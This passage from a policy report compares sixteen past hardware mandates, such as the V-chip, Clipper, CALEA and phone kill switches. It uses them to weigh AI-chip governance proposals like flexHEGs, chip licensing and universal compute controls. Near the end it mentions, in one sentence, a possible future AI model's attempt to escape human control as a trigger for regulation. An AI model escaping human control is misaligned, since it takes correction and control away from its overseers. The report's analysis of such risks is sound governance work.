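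The chip measures have a better chance as part of the defence bill because Congress has passed one every year for about half a century. Darrell West of the Brookings Institution said in Marketplace's *The Nvidia scandal has Congress eyeing legislation to rein in chip sales* (2026) that Trump would have to sign almost anything in the bill because he wanted the defence spending. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs the advocacy group Alliance for Secure AI, estimated a chance of up to 65% that at least a couple of the chip measures would pass. He gave that estimate before news of Scott's approval, which Eastland thinks has greatly improved the odds.

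As of 4 December, leaders had not released the final text, which could differ from the June version on deadlines, exemptions or the choice of mechanisms. If the bill kept the June deadlines and the president signed it at the end of December 2026, Commerce would have to tell Congress by late July 2027 which mechanisms it planned to propose. Manufacturers would not learn until then whether they had to change the software on their chips or could rely on audits and paperwork.

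## What separates the mandates that lasted from those that did not

It is too early to tell whether location checks on AI chips will last, but most of the older controls have had time to succeed or fail. The table compares sixteen controls. Two of them, the V-chip in American televisions and the anti-theft lock on phones, lasted even though manufacturers advertised them and they can block the use of a device, which suggests that people don't reject every control they can see.

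The last column gives the results of the four tests in order.

| Control | What it does | Suppliers | Who pays | Do users notice? | Legal basis | Foreign sales | Adopted / lasted / did its job / harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seat-belt interlock, 1973 | Stops a car from starting | Few carmakers | Car buyers | Yes, often | Agency rule | No known effect | Yes / no / unclear / annoyance |
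| Printer dots, 1984 | Record the printer and the time | 18 makers in the largest survey | Printer makers | No | Agreements | No known effect | Yes / yes / unproven / lost anonymity |
| Copy limits on recorders, 1992 and 1998 | Refuse or spoil copies | Few recorder makers | Recorder makers | When copying | Statute | No known effect | Yes / yes for video / unclear / little known |
| Clipper, 1993 | Gives police access to calls | One telephone maker | Buyers, mainly the government | Through publicity | Voluntary standard, purchases | Industry feared losses | Barely / no / no / wasted money |
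| CALEA, 1994 | Gives police access to calls | Few switch makers | Government and carriers | No | Statute | No known effect | Yes / yes / partly / security risk |
| Banknote detection, mid-1990s | Refuses to copy money | One detector for home devices, few printer makers | Central banks supply the detector | Rarely | Agreements | No known effect | Yes / yes / unproven / blocks some lawful copies |
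| V-chip, 2000 | Blocks programmes that parents select | All television makers | Television buyers | Only if they turn it on | Statute | No known effect | Yes / yes / little / little known |
| Broadcast flag, 2003 | Limits digital copying | Many receiver makers | Receiver makers and buyers | Would when copying | Agency rule, struck down | No known effect | No / no / untested / untested |
| WAPI, 2003 | Encrypts wireless links | Few chip makers | Foreign makers | Hardly | National standard | Chip makers threatened to stop selling | Not as a mandate / no / untested / untested |
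| Green Dam, 2009 | Blocks websites | One developer, many PC makers | Government | Yes | Ministry order | US trade complaint | Barely / no / poorly / security holes |
| Phone anti-theft lock, 2013 | Makes a stolen phone hard to reuse | Few phone makers | Phone makers | After a theft or resale | Company choice, then state laws | No known effect | Yes / yes / partly / thieves pressure owners |
| Router software locks, 2014 | Protect radio settings | Many brands, few chip makers | Router makers | Few do | Condition of certification | No known effect | Yes / yes / unclear / blocked repairs |
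| Russian apps and Max, 2021 and 2025 | Add required apps; Max exposes messages | Few phone makers | Phone makers | Yes | Statute and decrees | Apple refused Max | On Android / too early / little use / lost privacy |
| Impaired-driving detection, 2021 | Would stop or restrict drivers | Few carmakers | Car buyers | Would if it refused them | Statute, no final rule | No known effect | Not yet / too early / untested / untested |
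| Sanchar Saathi, 2025 | Reports and blocks stolen phones | Few phone makers | Phone makers | Yes | Ministry order | Apple resisted | No / no / untested / feared surveillance |
| AI chip location checks, 2025 | Show roughly where a chip is | Few chip designers | Chip makers and customers | Yes | Pending bill | Disputed | Partly, by Nvidia / too early / untested / feared distrust |

Seven of these controls lasted: printer dots, copy protection on video recorders, CALEA, banknote detection, the V-chip, the phone lock and router locks. Ordinary owners seldom encounter them, and there is no evidence that any of them cost its makers foreign sales. Their legal basis ranges from an act of Congress to a private understanding.

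### The V-chip

Congress required the V-chip in 1996, and since January 2000 every new television sold in the United States with a screen of 13 inches or more has had to include one. Broadcasters send a code with each programme that gives its rating for age and content. The chip blocks nothing by default, but a parent can enter a password and choose which ratings to block.

Neither broadcasters nor parents were eager for the V-chip. According to Figliola's 2007 report for Congress, *The V-Chip and TV Ratings*, television executives feared smaller audiences and lower advertising revenue, and agreed to devise the ratings only under political pressure. In a 1998 survey described in the Los Angeles Times' *Study Rates TV Ratings System a Success*, more than two-thirds of parents said they would not rush to buy a set that could block programmes.

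*Parents' Use of the V-Chip to Supervise Children's Television Use* (Jordan and Woodard, 2003) describes a field experiment that tested whether parents would use the chip once they had it. The researchers gave new televisions to 110 families in the Philadelphia area without revealing the study's purpose, and showed about half of the mothers how to program the chip. A year later, nine families (8%) had it switched on, 24 had tried it but given up or turned it off, and 77 had never tried it. Over a third said their television could not block programmes by rating, although the researchers had told them it could.

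The design was partly to blame. Parents had to go through at least five menus and then set a password, a step that several families missed. When the researchers programmed the chip for 28 families and asked them to leave it on for a month, the mothers gave it a median score of 8 out of 10, and 23 thought they were at least somewhat likely to keep using it. But about a third of the families who never tried the chip said they did not need it, so better menus would not have persuaded everyone to use it.

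National surveys also found low use. The Kaiser Family Foundation (2001) reported that 7% of all parents used the V-chip, and that 53% of those who owned one did not know they had it. According to Figliola, use had reached 15% of parents by 2004. In 2007 the FCC called the chip's effectiveness limited, but the requirement stayed in place.

In April 2026 the FCC (2026) was still asking whether the public knew that the V-chip could block programmes. Three industry groups, the Motion Picture Association, National Association of Broadcasters and NCTA, replied in their *Joint Comments* (2026) that 40% of parents in a 2024 survey used either a V-chip or the controls on their cable or satellite service. The industry's ratings board commissioned the survey, which did not separate the two. It also found that children now watch more streamed programmes than live television, and parents have other controls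 for streaming.

### The anti-theft lock on phones

In September 2013 Apple added Activation Lock to the iPhone. If an owner disables a stolen phone remotely, nobody can reactivate it without the owner's password. Prosecutors across the country had begun demanding such a feature that year (Consumer Reports, 2015). Minnesota and California then passed laws that took effect in July 2015. Minnesota required manufacturers only to make the feature available (The Christian Science Monitor, *Minnesota passes first-in-nation smart phone 'kill switch' law*), while California required them to turn it on by default (Fortune, 2014).

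The best-known theft figures come from before either law took effect. MacRumors (2015) reported that in the year after Apple introduced the lock, iPhone thefts fell by 25% in New York, 40% in San Francisco and 50% in London. PhoneArena's *As new kill-switch bill becomes law in California* reports that smartphone thefts nationwide fell from 3.1 million in 2013 to 2.1 million in 2014. But Consumer Reports warned that a slight change in its survey method could account for some of the drop.

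Comparing iPhones with Samsung phones, which had no such lock at first, is more useful because a general fall in crime should have affected both brands. IBTimes UK's *Apple Kill Switch Makes Stolen iPhones Unsellable Worldwide* cites a report that iPhone thefts in London fell by 24% within months of the lock's introduction, while Samsung thefts rose by 3%. Some thieves may have switched brands, so the lock probably protected iPhone owners more than it reduced theft overall. None of these figures measures what the state laws added. Their effect would be hard to isolate in Minnesota anyway, because the same law barred retailers from paying cash for used phones, according to Security Magazine's *Minnesota Enacts Nation's First Law Requiring Smartphone Kill Switch* (2014).

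The lock also became less effective as thieves adapted. The criminologist Farrell (2015) predicted this in *Preventing phone theft and robbery* because thieves had evaded network blacklists by giving stolen phones new identification numbers. He suspected that thieves would also find a way to revive stolen phones, since lawmakers wanted owners to be able to revive recovered ones. IBTimes UK reports that about 80% of the devices stolen in London were being reactivated abroad before Apple and the Metropolitan Police began sharing data on them. The force's commissioner said in June 2026 that the figure had fallen to 20% or less.

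Phone thefts and robberies have also fallen in London, from 81,439 in 2024 to 71,867 in 2025. There were 39,793 in the first eight months of 2026, 19% fewer than in the same months of 2025 (Telecompaper, *Mobile UK welcomes mobile phone theft crackdown in London*). Police work may explain much of this fall. According to The National's *London phone theft crackdown leads to 700 arrests* (2026), officers broke up a gang that may have exported about 40% of the phones stolen in London in 2024 and 2025. Thieves have also begun to trick or threaten owners into giving up their passwords, which a stronger lock cannot prevent.

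### Whether user benefit explains the two exceptions

User benefit explains fairly well why the phone lock mandate lasted. Owners want stolen phones to be worthless to thieves, and Apple built the lock before any law required it. A law can still help, because a lock deters thieves only if they expect most phones to have one, and owners who never change their settings will have it only if it is on by default.

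The V-chip is different because most parents never used it and so got no benefit from it. It lasted because a statute required it and it did not affect people who ignored it. A visible control can therefore last if it helps owners or if it does not affect those who ignore it.

The owner holds the password to both controls. People accept devices that can restrict a child or a thief, but this is weak evidence that they will accept one that restricts its owner on the state's behalf.

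### Technical flaws or lost markets

The Clipper and Green Dam cases do not show whether technical flaws or lost markets end a control, because critics were publishing flaws in both at the same time as companies or trade officials were objecting to the controls.

China suspended the WAPI mandate under commercial and diplomatic pressure, although nobody had publicly demonstrated a flaw in it. CALEA never threatened anyone's exports, and it has survived both the Athens wiretaps, which exploited a similar function, and the Salt Typhoon intrusions. Router locks also survived the objection that they would stop owners from fixing security flaws. These cases suggest that a mandate's survival depends more on whether it threatens sales than on whether it has known security problems.

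This supports the political view of which controls survive, but it doesn't show that the surviving controls are safe. The two explanations also overlap, since distrust of Clipper's escrow may have contributed to the threat to foreign sales. Neither explains the failure of the broadcast flag, which a court stopped, or of the seat-belt interlock, which angry drivers stopped.

Sales records could settle the dispute if they showed customers choosing between two similar products, only one of which had the control. Clipper's sales don't allow that comparison because its rivals were also cheaper. The Chip Security Act might allow it if the Commerce Department accepted either audits or on-chip checks and manufacturers let customers choose. A customer who accepted audits but refused the on-chip check would be objecting to the check itself, not to American oversight in general. The internal papers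 of the Clinton administration's encryption committee might show whether officials in the 1990s expected foreign buyers to leave because of escrow itself or because rival products were just as good.

### Few suppliers without secrecy

Printer dots and banknote detection, the strongest cases for the supplier view, spread quietly. But secrecy is not always necessary, since Congress passed CALEA openly and Apple advertised its lock to customers.

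Having few suppliers is not enough either. The mandates for seat-belt interlocks, WAPI and Sanchar Saathi did not last, though few companies made the cars, chips or phones involved. Companies in a concentrated industry can adopt a control together or, as with WAPI, refuse it together, so what they stand to gain or lose matters more than how many there are. Xerox used its marks to calm fears about forgery, the inkjet companies received a free detector and Apple gained a selling point. The V-chip mandate did not depend on a concentrated industry because the statute bound every company that sold televisions.

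The supplier view has not been tested on controls that record what ordinary owners do and give them nothing in return. Printer dots are the only lasting example in the table, and manufacturers introduced them secretly. Their survival after disclosure does not show whether customers would have accepted them if Xerox had announced them in 1984.

Records of the negotiations between governments and printer companies would help show whether secrecy helped the mandates last, particularly if a manufacturer had agreed only on condition of secrecy. Adobe said that the central banks had asked it not to publicise banknote detection, which suggests that governments may have wanted secrecy more than the companies did. A more direct test would be a law requiring manufacturers to state on the box that a printer adds tracking dots. If some manufacturers then offered printers without dots, sales would show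 how much buyers cared.

### Controls that refuse their users

Most of the controls that lasted block something the user tries to do, so the seat-belt interlock does not prove, as critics of new controls often claim, that people will not tolerate such machines. Scanners will not scan banknotes, video recorders spoiled copies of rented films, and routers block outside software.

These refusals affect few people, whereas the interlock affected every driver who disliked seat belts, often several times a day. The reason for a refusal may also matter, since someone who cannot copy a banknote can at least see why, while a sober driver whose car will not start has done nothing wrong.

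At 99.9% accuracy, impaired-driving detection would wrongly refuse a frequent driver about once a year. That is far more often than banknote detection stops an innocent user, but far less often than the interlock stopped drivers in 1973. No control in the table has had that error rate, so it is unclear from these cases how many wrongful refusals people would tolerate.

A British proposal may provide some evidence about why mandates last. In September 2026 the culture secretary, Lisa Nandy, told the House of Commons that the government would legislate to make companies such as Apple and Google stop children from taking, sharing or viewing nude images on phones and tablets. The Straits Times' *Britain to make Apple, Google block nude images on kids’ devices* reports that the companies had been given three months to do this voluntarily, and that the restrictions would not apply to adults who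 had passed an age check. Detection software is bound to misjudge some innocent pictures, and adults might resent having to prove their age. But Nandy had not settled which devices the law would cover, and opponents such as Big Brother Watch object to surveillance as well as to blocking, so it may be hard to tell what people are reacting to.

The most useful evidence would be the number of wrongful refusals per user, along with complaints and attempts to disable the control, among people who had not chosen it. States testing breath sensors in their own vehicles could survey drivers before and after a wrong reading. Employees may complain less about a work vehicle than about their own car, so a rule phased in for private cars would provide better evidence.

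### What is missing from the record

Ten of the sixteen controls are American, and the only other countries with cases of their own are China, Russia and India. American courts can strike down an agency's rule and Congress can repeal it within months. A control that failed for those reasons might have survived in a country with weaker courts, or never been publicly disputed there.

The table also includes only cases that became known, usually because somebody sued, leaked a document or found the control by accident, so it cannot be used to calculate the success rate of secret controls. If governments had arranged ten secret controls, manufacturers had quietly dropped eight, and outsiders had discovered only the two that survived, secrecy would seem never to fail. It is equally possible that many secret controls are still working undetected, in which case the table understates how well secrecy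 works. Proposals that manufacturers refused in private are missing too.

It is also hard to tell which feature matters, because the seven controls that lasted all rarely bother owners, are mostly cheap and have no known effect on foreign sales. CALEA was expensive for carriers and the government but invisible to callers, and it lasted. This suggests that visibility matters more than cost, but it is only one case. A cheap control that often got in its owners' way and still lasted would be good evidence against the political view, but the table contains none.

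Of the seven controls that lasted, only the phone lock has theft figures for a comparable product without it, so for the other six the table is much stronger evidence of survival than of usefulness. The sixteen cases also provide less evidence than sixteen separate experiments would, because later courts, governments and companies had seen what happened to earlier controls.

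## Whether the record applies to controls in every computing device

Each of the sixteen controls in the comparison affects particular functions of a device, such as printing a page or starting a car. A universal compute control would affect calculation, which every function of a computer depends on. Its design would probably come from proposals for AI accelerators, some of which go much further than the location checks in the Chip Security Act.

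### Guarantees, licences and networking limits

The most ambitious proposal is the flexible hardware-enabled guarantee, or flexHEG. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes a tamper-proof enclosure that holds an AI chip and a second chip, the guarantee processor. Everything that enters or leaves the AI chip passes through the guarantee processor, which can record, encrypt and sign it. If anyone breaks into the enclosure, a separate circuit erases the secret keys and can permanently disable the AI chip by blowing microscopic fuses.

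The owner could use this equipment to prove a claim, for example that a company trained a model with less than an agreed amount of computing:

1. Each guarantee processor counts the operations that its chip performs and attaches the count to the result as a signed receipt.
2. The guarantee processor that receives the result adds its own chip's count, and tracks where each part came from to avoid counting work twice.
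3. The final receipt states only that the total is below the limit. The exact number, the model and the data stay private.

The guarantee processor could also enforce the limit by blocking any operation that would exceed it. The owner, one government or a group of governments would set the rules, depending on the version. The chip might stop working unless it installed a signed update about every three months.

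Offline licensing relies on operating licences, signed messages that have to expire because a chip's owner could block an order to stop. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes a design with 10,000 small circuits spread across a chip, each of which checks the licence and disables part of the chip if the licence is missing. At up to 40,000 transistors each, the circuits would add about 0.5% to the 80 billion in an Nvidia H100. In RAND's version, a chip with an expired licence keeps 1% of its performance. Petrie and colleagues suggest a more generous minimum, a "baseline ruleset" that would always allow small groups of chips to work and certain approved models to run.

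Networking limits depend on companies training the most capable AI models on thousands of chips that constantly exchange data. A chip could communicate at full speed with a fixed group of others but at less than one gigabyte a second with any chip outside it. However, start-ups have trained models with up to 10 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a model) over ordinary internet connections between continents. One project's computers synchronised only every 38 minutes. These models are far smaller than the leading ones, but they suggest that slow connections will become a weaker barrier.

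None of these controls is ready yet. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* rates on-chip networking limits as speculative and says that hardware-enforced licences and flexHEGs both still need research and development.

### Which chips the proposals cover

Even the version of flexHEGs that its designers call comprehensive covers only new AI chips for data centres. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* says governments could probably exempt consumer GPUs, because a state or large company could not secretly buy enough of them and nobody is likely ever to train very powerful models across large numbers of home computers. It adds that restricting new consumer chips would achieve little because governments could not recall the existing ones.

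The paper does suggest a milder measure for consumer chips, a small tax on general-purpose capability. The tax could encourage manufacturers to make most of these chips more like those in video game consoles, which make it difficult to run arbitrary software.

Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, would put controls in all newly made AI accelerators, although much of his argument concerns models people can download and run on their own computers. He cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, removed the safeguards of a commercial model. A limit on large training runs would not prevent modifications that small. His argument suggests a need for controls on consumer devices, which his proposal does not cover. Plan A's contingency for consumer chips remains the closest to a universal control.

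### Reasons to set the older cases aside

Clipper and CALEA were meant to give police the content of calls. A flexHEG can prove a claim about a calculation without showing anyone the data, so it needs no store of keys that decrypt people's communications. Somebody would still hold the keys that sign licences and updates. Because the guarantee processor has access to everything that enters and leaves the chip, a thief with enough of those keys might install an update that copied the owner's data. Requiring signatures from several governments would make the theft harder, as splitting Clipper's keys between two agencies did.

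David Dalrymple, who devised the flexHEG, wanted to prevent such misuse with rules that limited all future rules, so that no update could make a chip report to an authority. He and his co-authors now think this is probably infeasible, at least in early versions, because someone would have to define "backdoor" precisely in software that nobody could later correct. They conclude that the best way to protect owners is probably to use the chips only for verification and never force an update, though this would give up much of the power to enforce rules.

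A second difference is that flexHEG's designers would publish everything, unlike the designers of Clipper and the banknote detector. Rival states would not trust a secret flexHEG, so the proposal depends on an open design and on inspectors who dismantle randomly chosen chips. If they examined one in 1,000 and an attacker had altered 1,000 chips, the chance of examining at least one altered chip would be 1 − 0.999^1000, or about 63%. With 5,000 altered chips, it would exceed 99%. This is better protection than any of the older controls offered, though inspectors would probably miss a handful of altered chips.

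Advocates also have a treaty in mind. Foreign customers could avoid Clipper by buying from another country, but if every state that makes advanced chips joined a treaty, there would be no such supplier. Each state would also gain proof that its rivals were complying. Petrie and colleagues summarise a simple model in which states would keep to the agreement under three conditions:

- a state that broke away would have at most a 75% chance of winning the race for AI dominance;
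- states believe that uncoordinated development carries at least a 10% risk of catastrophe;
- states do not value winning at more than about 1.5 times the existing balance of power.

These figures are near the limit. By a rough calculation, if a lost race and a catastrophe are both worth nothing, breaking away is worth 0.9 × 0.75 × 1.5, or about 1.01, against 1 for keeping the agreement. The result depends on what governments believe, so a state that thought the danger was small or its lead was secure could still leave.

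These are good arguments for treating data-centre chips differently from Clipper, but they are much weaker for laptops. A laptop's owner would not be a party to the treaty and would get no proof of anything in return for the control. Early flexHEGs would also need a register of owners and occasional physical inspections, because nobody could yet trust the enclosure completely. Inspectors can visit data centres, but the same system for laptops would mean registering ordinary owners and visiting their homes.

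### Doctorow's argument about general-purpose computers

Cory Doctorow, a novelist and digital-rights campaigner, argued in his 2011 talk *The Coming War on General Computation* that the older disputes apply directly to computers. He compares two kinds of regulation. A legislature can ban hands-free phones from cars because a car without one is still a car. Nobody would try to stop bank robberies by regulating wheels, because nobody can make a wheel that works for everyone except robbers. Doctorow argues that a computer is more like the wheel, although legislators think of a program as a feature they can remove, like the phone.

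He says that nobody knows how to build a computer that runs every program "except for some program that we don't like". The nearest substitute is a complete computer with added software that watches the owner and overrides their choices. According to the talk's abstract in the Nebraska Library Commission's *Friday Video* (2012), computers have replaced every other kind of device, so a dispute that began with copyright would spread to cars and aircraft.

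Computing theory supports part of this argument. A general-purpose computer can run a program that imitates another computer, so a user can hide a forbidden program inside the imitation. In 1953 the mathematician Henry Rice published a proof that no procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will behave in a given way. A control could still catch many forbidden programs, but a determined user could keep rewriting a program until the control missed it.

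The argument is less effective against limits on the amount of computation. Disguising a calculation does not normally make it smaller, and running it inside an emulator usually makes it slower. A meter can count operations without identifying what the program does, so a very large training run would stand out in a data centre however its programmers had written it.

A laptop's operation count is much less informative, because an evening of gaming may involve as many operations as a small AI task. Users could also split a large task into smaller jobs. A RAND analysis found that the developers of BLOOM, a large language model, could in theory have hidden its training as 58 separate jobs. A universal control would therefore need either a limit so high that few devices reached it, or a way to judge what each device was calculating.

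### Recognising a forbidden calculation

Forbidden calculations, like gun parts, lack the kind of mark that lets a detector recognize banknotes. The multiplications that train an AI model are also common in games and photo editing, and a programmer can disguise a calculation without changing its result.

In one test, software identified AI training jobs with 95% accuracy across ten types of model from signs such as power use and network traffic. That is impressive for a cooperative data centre, but researchers have not systematically tested such software against people trying to deceive it. The software identified training in general, most of which is lawful, and even a perfect classifier could not determine the user's purpose. Petrie and colleagues give the example of searching a computer system for weaknesses, which involves the same calculation whether the user wants to repair or exploit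 them.

A control could avoid this problem by having each device run only programs that carry an approved signature, which is as easy to check as a mark on a banknote. iPhones and game consoles already restrict software in a similar way, and people buy them in large numbers, which weakens Doctorow's suggestion that such devices are simply computers with spyware. But their buyers can also own an ordinary computer, and a universal control would remove that alternative.

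### The difference in scale

Nvidia designs most AI accelerators, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Only TSMC, Samsung and Intel lead in the most advanced chip manufacturing, and they also make the main processors for most new phones and personal computers. A control limited to those processors would therefore involve few factories, so the number of suppliers is not the main obstacle. Many more companies make older and simpler processors.

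The number of devices is a greater obstacle. O'Gara and colleagues cite a 2023 rate of fewer than one high-end data-centre AI chip in every 400,000 chips, which implies fewer than 2.5 million among the roughly one trillion chips sold each year. But most of the trillion are memory, sensors and simple controllers, so phones and personal computers are a fairer comparison. Manufacturers sell well over a billion phones and about 250 million computers in a typical year, more than 500 for each of those AI chips. Shipments of AI chips have grown quickly since 2023, but even a tenfold increase would leave more than 50 phones and computers for each one.

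Old devices would also stay in use. For accelerators, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years to develop on-chip controls and four more years for them to spread widely. Households replace equipment more slowly than data centres. If people replaced one in six personal computers each year and every new one had the control, about 16% would still lack it after ten years. If governments waited until the mid-2030s, as they might under Plan A, many computers without the control would still be in use in the late 2040s.

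Those computers might supply a useful part of what Plan A estimates a frontier training run would need, but they would be the oldest and slowest machines, and gathering them in secret would still be hard.

### California's age signal

The newest requirement for computing devices in general is California's Digital Age Assurance Act, which concerns children. Governor Gavin Newsom signed it in October 2025, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027. According to Tom's Hardware's *California introduces age verification law for all operating systems*, it applies to anyone who develops, licenses or controls the operating system on a computer, mobile device "or any other general purpose computing device".

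Windows Central's *A new California law requires age checks in Windows* quotes the law's main duties. The operating system must ask for the user's age or birth date when someone sets up an account. It must then tell any app developer who requests the information whether the user is under 13, 13 to 15, 16 or 17, or an adult. The law treats a developer who receives this signal as knowing the user's age range. Violations cost up to $2,500 for each affected child, or $7,500 if intentional.

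The bill passed both chambers without a vote against it, which is evidence that legislators will regulate every general-purpose device if the purpose is popular and the burden is small. The system accepts whatever age the user enters and, unlike laws in Texas and Utah, requires no identity document, so it causes few wrongful refusals, but children can easily lie. SlashGear's *New CA Law Requires Age Verification For All Computers* reports that in March 2026 more than 400 scientists signed an open letter against age-verification systems, and describes only some of their arguments as relevant to California's version.

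Objections from open-source projects changed the bill. Many versions of Linux, a free operating system, have no central accounts, and volunteers around the world distribute and modify them. GrapheneOS, a privacy-focused version of Android, indicated that it would not comply even if devices with its software could not be sold in some regions. Tom's Hardware's *California lawmakers unanimously pass Linux exemption from age-verification law* reports that legislators then approved an exemption for software under common open-source licences.

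Novaknown's *California’s ‘Linux Exemption’ May Be Much Bigger Than Linux* (2026) points out that the amendment, which lawmakers passed on 27 August, exempts any entity that distributes a qualifying operating system or application. Microsoft and Google both distribute open-source software, so they might claim the exemption for Windows and Android. Neither a court nor the state's Attorney General had settled the question, and on 31 August the official record did not yet show the bill reaching the governor.

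An exemption for Linux barely weakens the age signal because few children will install another operating system to avoid it. The same exemption would defeat a compute control in the operating system because the people it targets would have a strong reason to switch. The control would have to be in the processor, and an update could not easily add it to older machines. California's law is therefore good evidence that a device-wide mandate can pass, but weak evidence that a compute control could be introduced the same way.

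### Four political routes

Petrie and colleagues expect controls to begin in data centres abroad, where a government could allow chip exports only if the chips are secure. The United States announced such a rule in January 2025 but withdrew it that May. The closest precedent is the 1990s offer to allow encryption exports in return for key recovery, which failed as companies feared losing foreign customers. Chip makers might sell one design at home and abroad, as software companies did then, so the controls could reach domestic buyers too. But an export rule for accelerators would not cover laptops.

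**Certification.** Governments could add protection against tampering to security standards for data centres, or require it in the chips they buy. Gomes compares this with aircraft safety, where regulators certify designs, investigate failures and update their standards. For consumer devices, the precedent is the FCC's router rule, which some manufacturers met by locking more than the rule required. Most phones and laptops already need FCC certification because they contain radios. But the broadcast flag ruling suggests that the FCC could not use its general powers to control what a device calculates, so the agency would probably need a new statute.

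The most encouraging precedent for a treaty is the central banks' work on counterfeiting, because the banks shared an interest and gave manufacturers a finished detector. The OECD's encryption guidelines are less encouraging, because governments with different interests agreed only on wording that left each free to choose its own policy. Gomes cites the Montreal Protocol, under which countries phased out chemicals that damage the ozone layer while tolerating a transition of several years. The comparison works if the aim is to reduce uncontrolled computing, but it is weaker if a group of old chips could still train a dangerous model.

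**A reaction to a disaster.** Petrie and colleagues suggest that a serious misuse of AI, or a model's attempt to escape human control, could persuade governments to act. The impaired-driving law similarly followed the Abbas family's deaths, and smuggling cases and the scandal at Nvidia increased support for the Chip Security Act. A universal control is most likely to gain support after a disaster that involves ordinary computers, because the other routes mostly begin and end with data centres. But a mandate can pass years before the technology is ready, as the impaired-driving law did. After an AI disaster, legislators in a hurry might choose the software locks that phones and consoles already use, since a guarantee processor could take years to develop.
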